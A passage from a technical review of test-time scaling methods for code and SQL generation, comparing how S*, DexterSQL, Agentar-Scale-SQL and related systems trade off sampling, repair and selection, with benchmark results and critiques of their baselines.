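VRR also takes longer than writing the programs. On LiveCodeBench, Gemma wrote the five programs in 40 seconds and VRR took another 109 seconds, long enough to write about 14 more programs at the same rate. VRR was still faster than selection alone, which took 156 seconds, although the researchers warn that differences in batching and caching make these times a poor comparison. Selection alone requires 144 judgements per problem because it compares 12 pairs of programs on three criteria, four times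 each. It would take less computation to generate more programs, discard those that fail a public test, and judge only the rest.

Evidence from smaller models gives some reason to expect such a rival to do well. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared several methods with plain repeated sampling on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the same number of generated tokens for each. None was significantly better than repeated sampling, and six were significantly worse, all of which have the model judge or rewrite its own output. This doesn't settle the question for VRR, because the uncertainty was wide enough to hide modest benefits and VRR uses much larger models and public tests.

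### Repairing every candidate before selecting

S\*, an earlier system by Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\*: Test Time Scaling for Code Generation*, reverses the order. It repairs first and selects once, at the end:

1. The generator writes 16 programs.
2. The system runs each on the public tests. If a program fails, the model sees the results and revises it, for at most two rounds.
3. A model writes test inputs, and the system groups programs that return the same outputs.
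4. For each pair of groups, the model takes one program from each and looks for an input on which they differ. The system runs both, and the model picks the better program after seeing the outputs.
5. The system returns a random program from the group with the most wins.

S\* revises only programs that have failed a public test. If the tests are valid, those programs are wrong, so S\* doesn't need to keep the originals alongside their repairs. Its selection step is also easier for the model than writing complete tests, because the model chooses an input and then judges which of two actual outputs is right, rather than predicting the output itself.

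On the 511-problem version of LiveCodeBench, S\* did far better than either of its parts:

| Model | One program | Vote among 16 | One program, up to two repairs | S\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 29.4% | 40.5% | 39.9% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47.4% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 46.6% | 51.7% | 61.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 62.1% | 67.3% | 59.3% | 76.3% |
| o1-mini | 76.5% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 85.3% |

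But S\* can write up to 48 programs per problem, while the vote had 16 and the repair loop had at most three. The comparison lacks a baseline that draws 48 fresh samples, filters them with the public tests and then selects among them as S\* does.

Li and colleagues tested the two stages separately, using eight samples on a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems. Two rounds of repair raised QwQ's score from 72.6% to 74.2%. These figures appear to be coverage, since they exceed the model's final accuracy in the same setting. Further rounds added little, as did having the model write extra tests to debug against.

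More samples may well have added more than the repairs did. In another of their experiments, QwQ's success rate rose from about 50% with one sample to 80% with 32, an average of six points for each doubling. The later doublings probably added less, but going from eight samples to 16 would need to add only 1.6 points to match the repairs. Repair takes less computation than it might seem, though, because only programs that fail a public test need it.

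For the selection stage, Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among the repaired programs. Averaged over four models, the results were:

| How the system chooses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random among programs that pass the public tests | 53.8% |
| By tests that a model writes, with expected outputs | 55.3% |
| By a model's opinion of each pair | 55.7% |
| By inputs that separate each pair | 57.5% |

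The S\* paper concludes that tests written by a model are no better than the public tests alone, but this relies on a printed average of 53.1%, whereas the four results behind it average 55.3%. Choosing between programs using inputs that separate them did best for every model, with an average lead of about two points over the next best method. On CodeContests, S\* raised o1-mini from 32.7% to 48.5%, still short of the 58.2% that a perfect choice among the same programs would have reached.

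### S\* without public tests

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, ran the selection stage of S\* without public tests, and therefore without repair. With 18 samples on the same LiveCodeBench problems, it scored lower than majority voting for four of seven models. For GPT-4o mini it reached 47.7%, compared with 61.3% for the full system with 16 samples. Public tests therefore seem to account for most of the benefit, but the comparison can't separate the effect of repairing programs that failed them from the effect of discarding those programs. Filtering fresh samples with the public tests would give the benefit of discarding without repair.

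The same experiment shows that selection can use many tokens. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this version of S\* used 27.2 million input tokens over the benchmark, while He and colleagues' own method used 1.1 million. Their method uses fuzzing, which automatically generates inputs that reach new parts of a program. It runs all the candidates on these inputs and, from the largest group, picks the program whose outputs agree best with those of the others in the group. It beat the S\* selection stage for all seven models, scoring 54.4% with GPT-4o mini.

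However, using the saved tokens for extra samples might not improve accuracy much. When He and colleagues increased the number of samples for GPT-4.1 nano from eight to 18, accuracy rose only from 53.8% to 54.4%. Whether extra samples help more than repairs depends on how well the system can choose among the samples.

### Correcting SQL before selecting

SQL has no public tests, so a system that follows the same order needs another way to tell which queries to correct. *DexterSQL* (Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026) uses rules learned from past mistakes. Before any user asks a question, a model writes queries for about 3,000 training questions and explains why the wrong ones failed. The system discards explanations that apply to only one database, groups the rest, and turns each frequent mistake into a rule.

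One rule is that the model should convert one of the numbers in a ratio to a decimal before dividing. Otherwise SQLite, the database software, drops the fractional part of the result. For example, if one examination has the diagnosis PSS and two have SLE, SQLite returns a ratio of 0 instead of 0.5.

To answer a new question, DexterSQL works as follows:

1. Write 12 queries, four with each of three prompting methods.
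2. Check each query's syntax, run it, and have a model revise it in light of any errors or suspicious results.
3. Have the model decide which rules apply to the revised query, if any, and correct the query accordingly.
4. Group the corrected queries by result. If more than 60% return the same result, return one of them. Otherwise, have the model compare queries from the largest groups in pairs.

The uncorrected queries don't take part in the selection, so any protection against breaking correct queries has to come earlier. DexterSQL tests each rule on correct and wrong training queries and accepts it only if it breaks fewer than one query for every five it fixes. That ratio depends on the share of queries that are already correct. If half the training queries used to test a rule were correct, a rule just within the limit would break almost one query for every two it fixed in a set where 70%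 were correct. Pramanik and colleagues don't report how many correct queries the rules broke on the final benchmark.

The rules helped overall. On BIRD's development questions, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the full system scored 70.4%. Without the rules it scored 67.5%, or about 44 fewer correct answers. This was the largest drop from removing any one of the system's three new components. Both versions kept the general revision in step 2, so the difference reflects only the rules.

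Selection by the language model mattered less. DexterSQL scored 69.6% when it always took the largest group and 69.8% when it always asked the model to compare groups. Using the 60% threshold got about 12 more questions right than always taking the largest group, but the researchers found that threshold on the same questions they used for the final score. A perfect choice among the 12 corrected queries would have scored 77.9%.

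More samples probably could not have replaced the rules. DexterSQL scored 69.2% with only the best of the three prompting methods, which apparently meant four queries instead of 12. Tripling the pool and varying the prompts therefore added 1.2 points, while the rules added 2.9. The rules contain information from thousands of reference queries, which the generator can't produce by trying again. If it always omits the decimal conversion, for example, every new sample will lack it. A system could instead put the rules in the prompt for the first draft, which would avoid up to 24 model calls per question, but Pramanik and colleagues did not test this.

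*Agentar-Scale-SQL* also refines queries before selecting one, but it has no such rules and gained less from correction. One model repairs queries with invalid syntax, and another looks for logical mistakes in one query from each group with the same result. Removing this stage lowered accuracy on BIRD from 74.90% to 74.38%, or eight fewer correct answers. Replacing the trained selector with a vote led to 28 fewer, and removing either of the two generators led to at least 58 fewer, so this system gained far more from a more varied pool than from refinement.

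Its pool contained a correct query for 84.29% of the questions, more than nine points above its final accuracy. *KwaiSQL* (2026) reports a similar gap on its benchmark, where 16 samples included a correct query for 82.83% of questions but final accuracy was 74.67%. In such a system, a single correct query added by repair may go unselected, just like one added by extra sampling. DexterSQL's rules may help more because they apply to all 12 queries. If several queries share a mistake, the rules can correct it in all of them, so the right result can win the vote.
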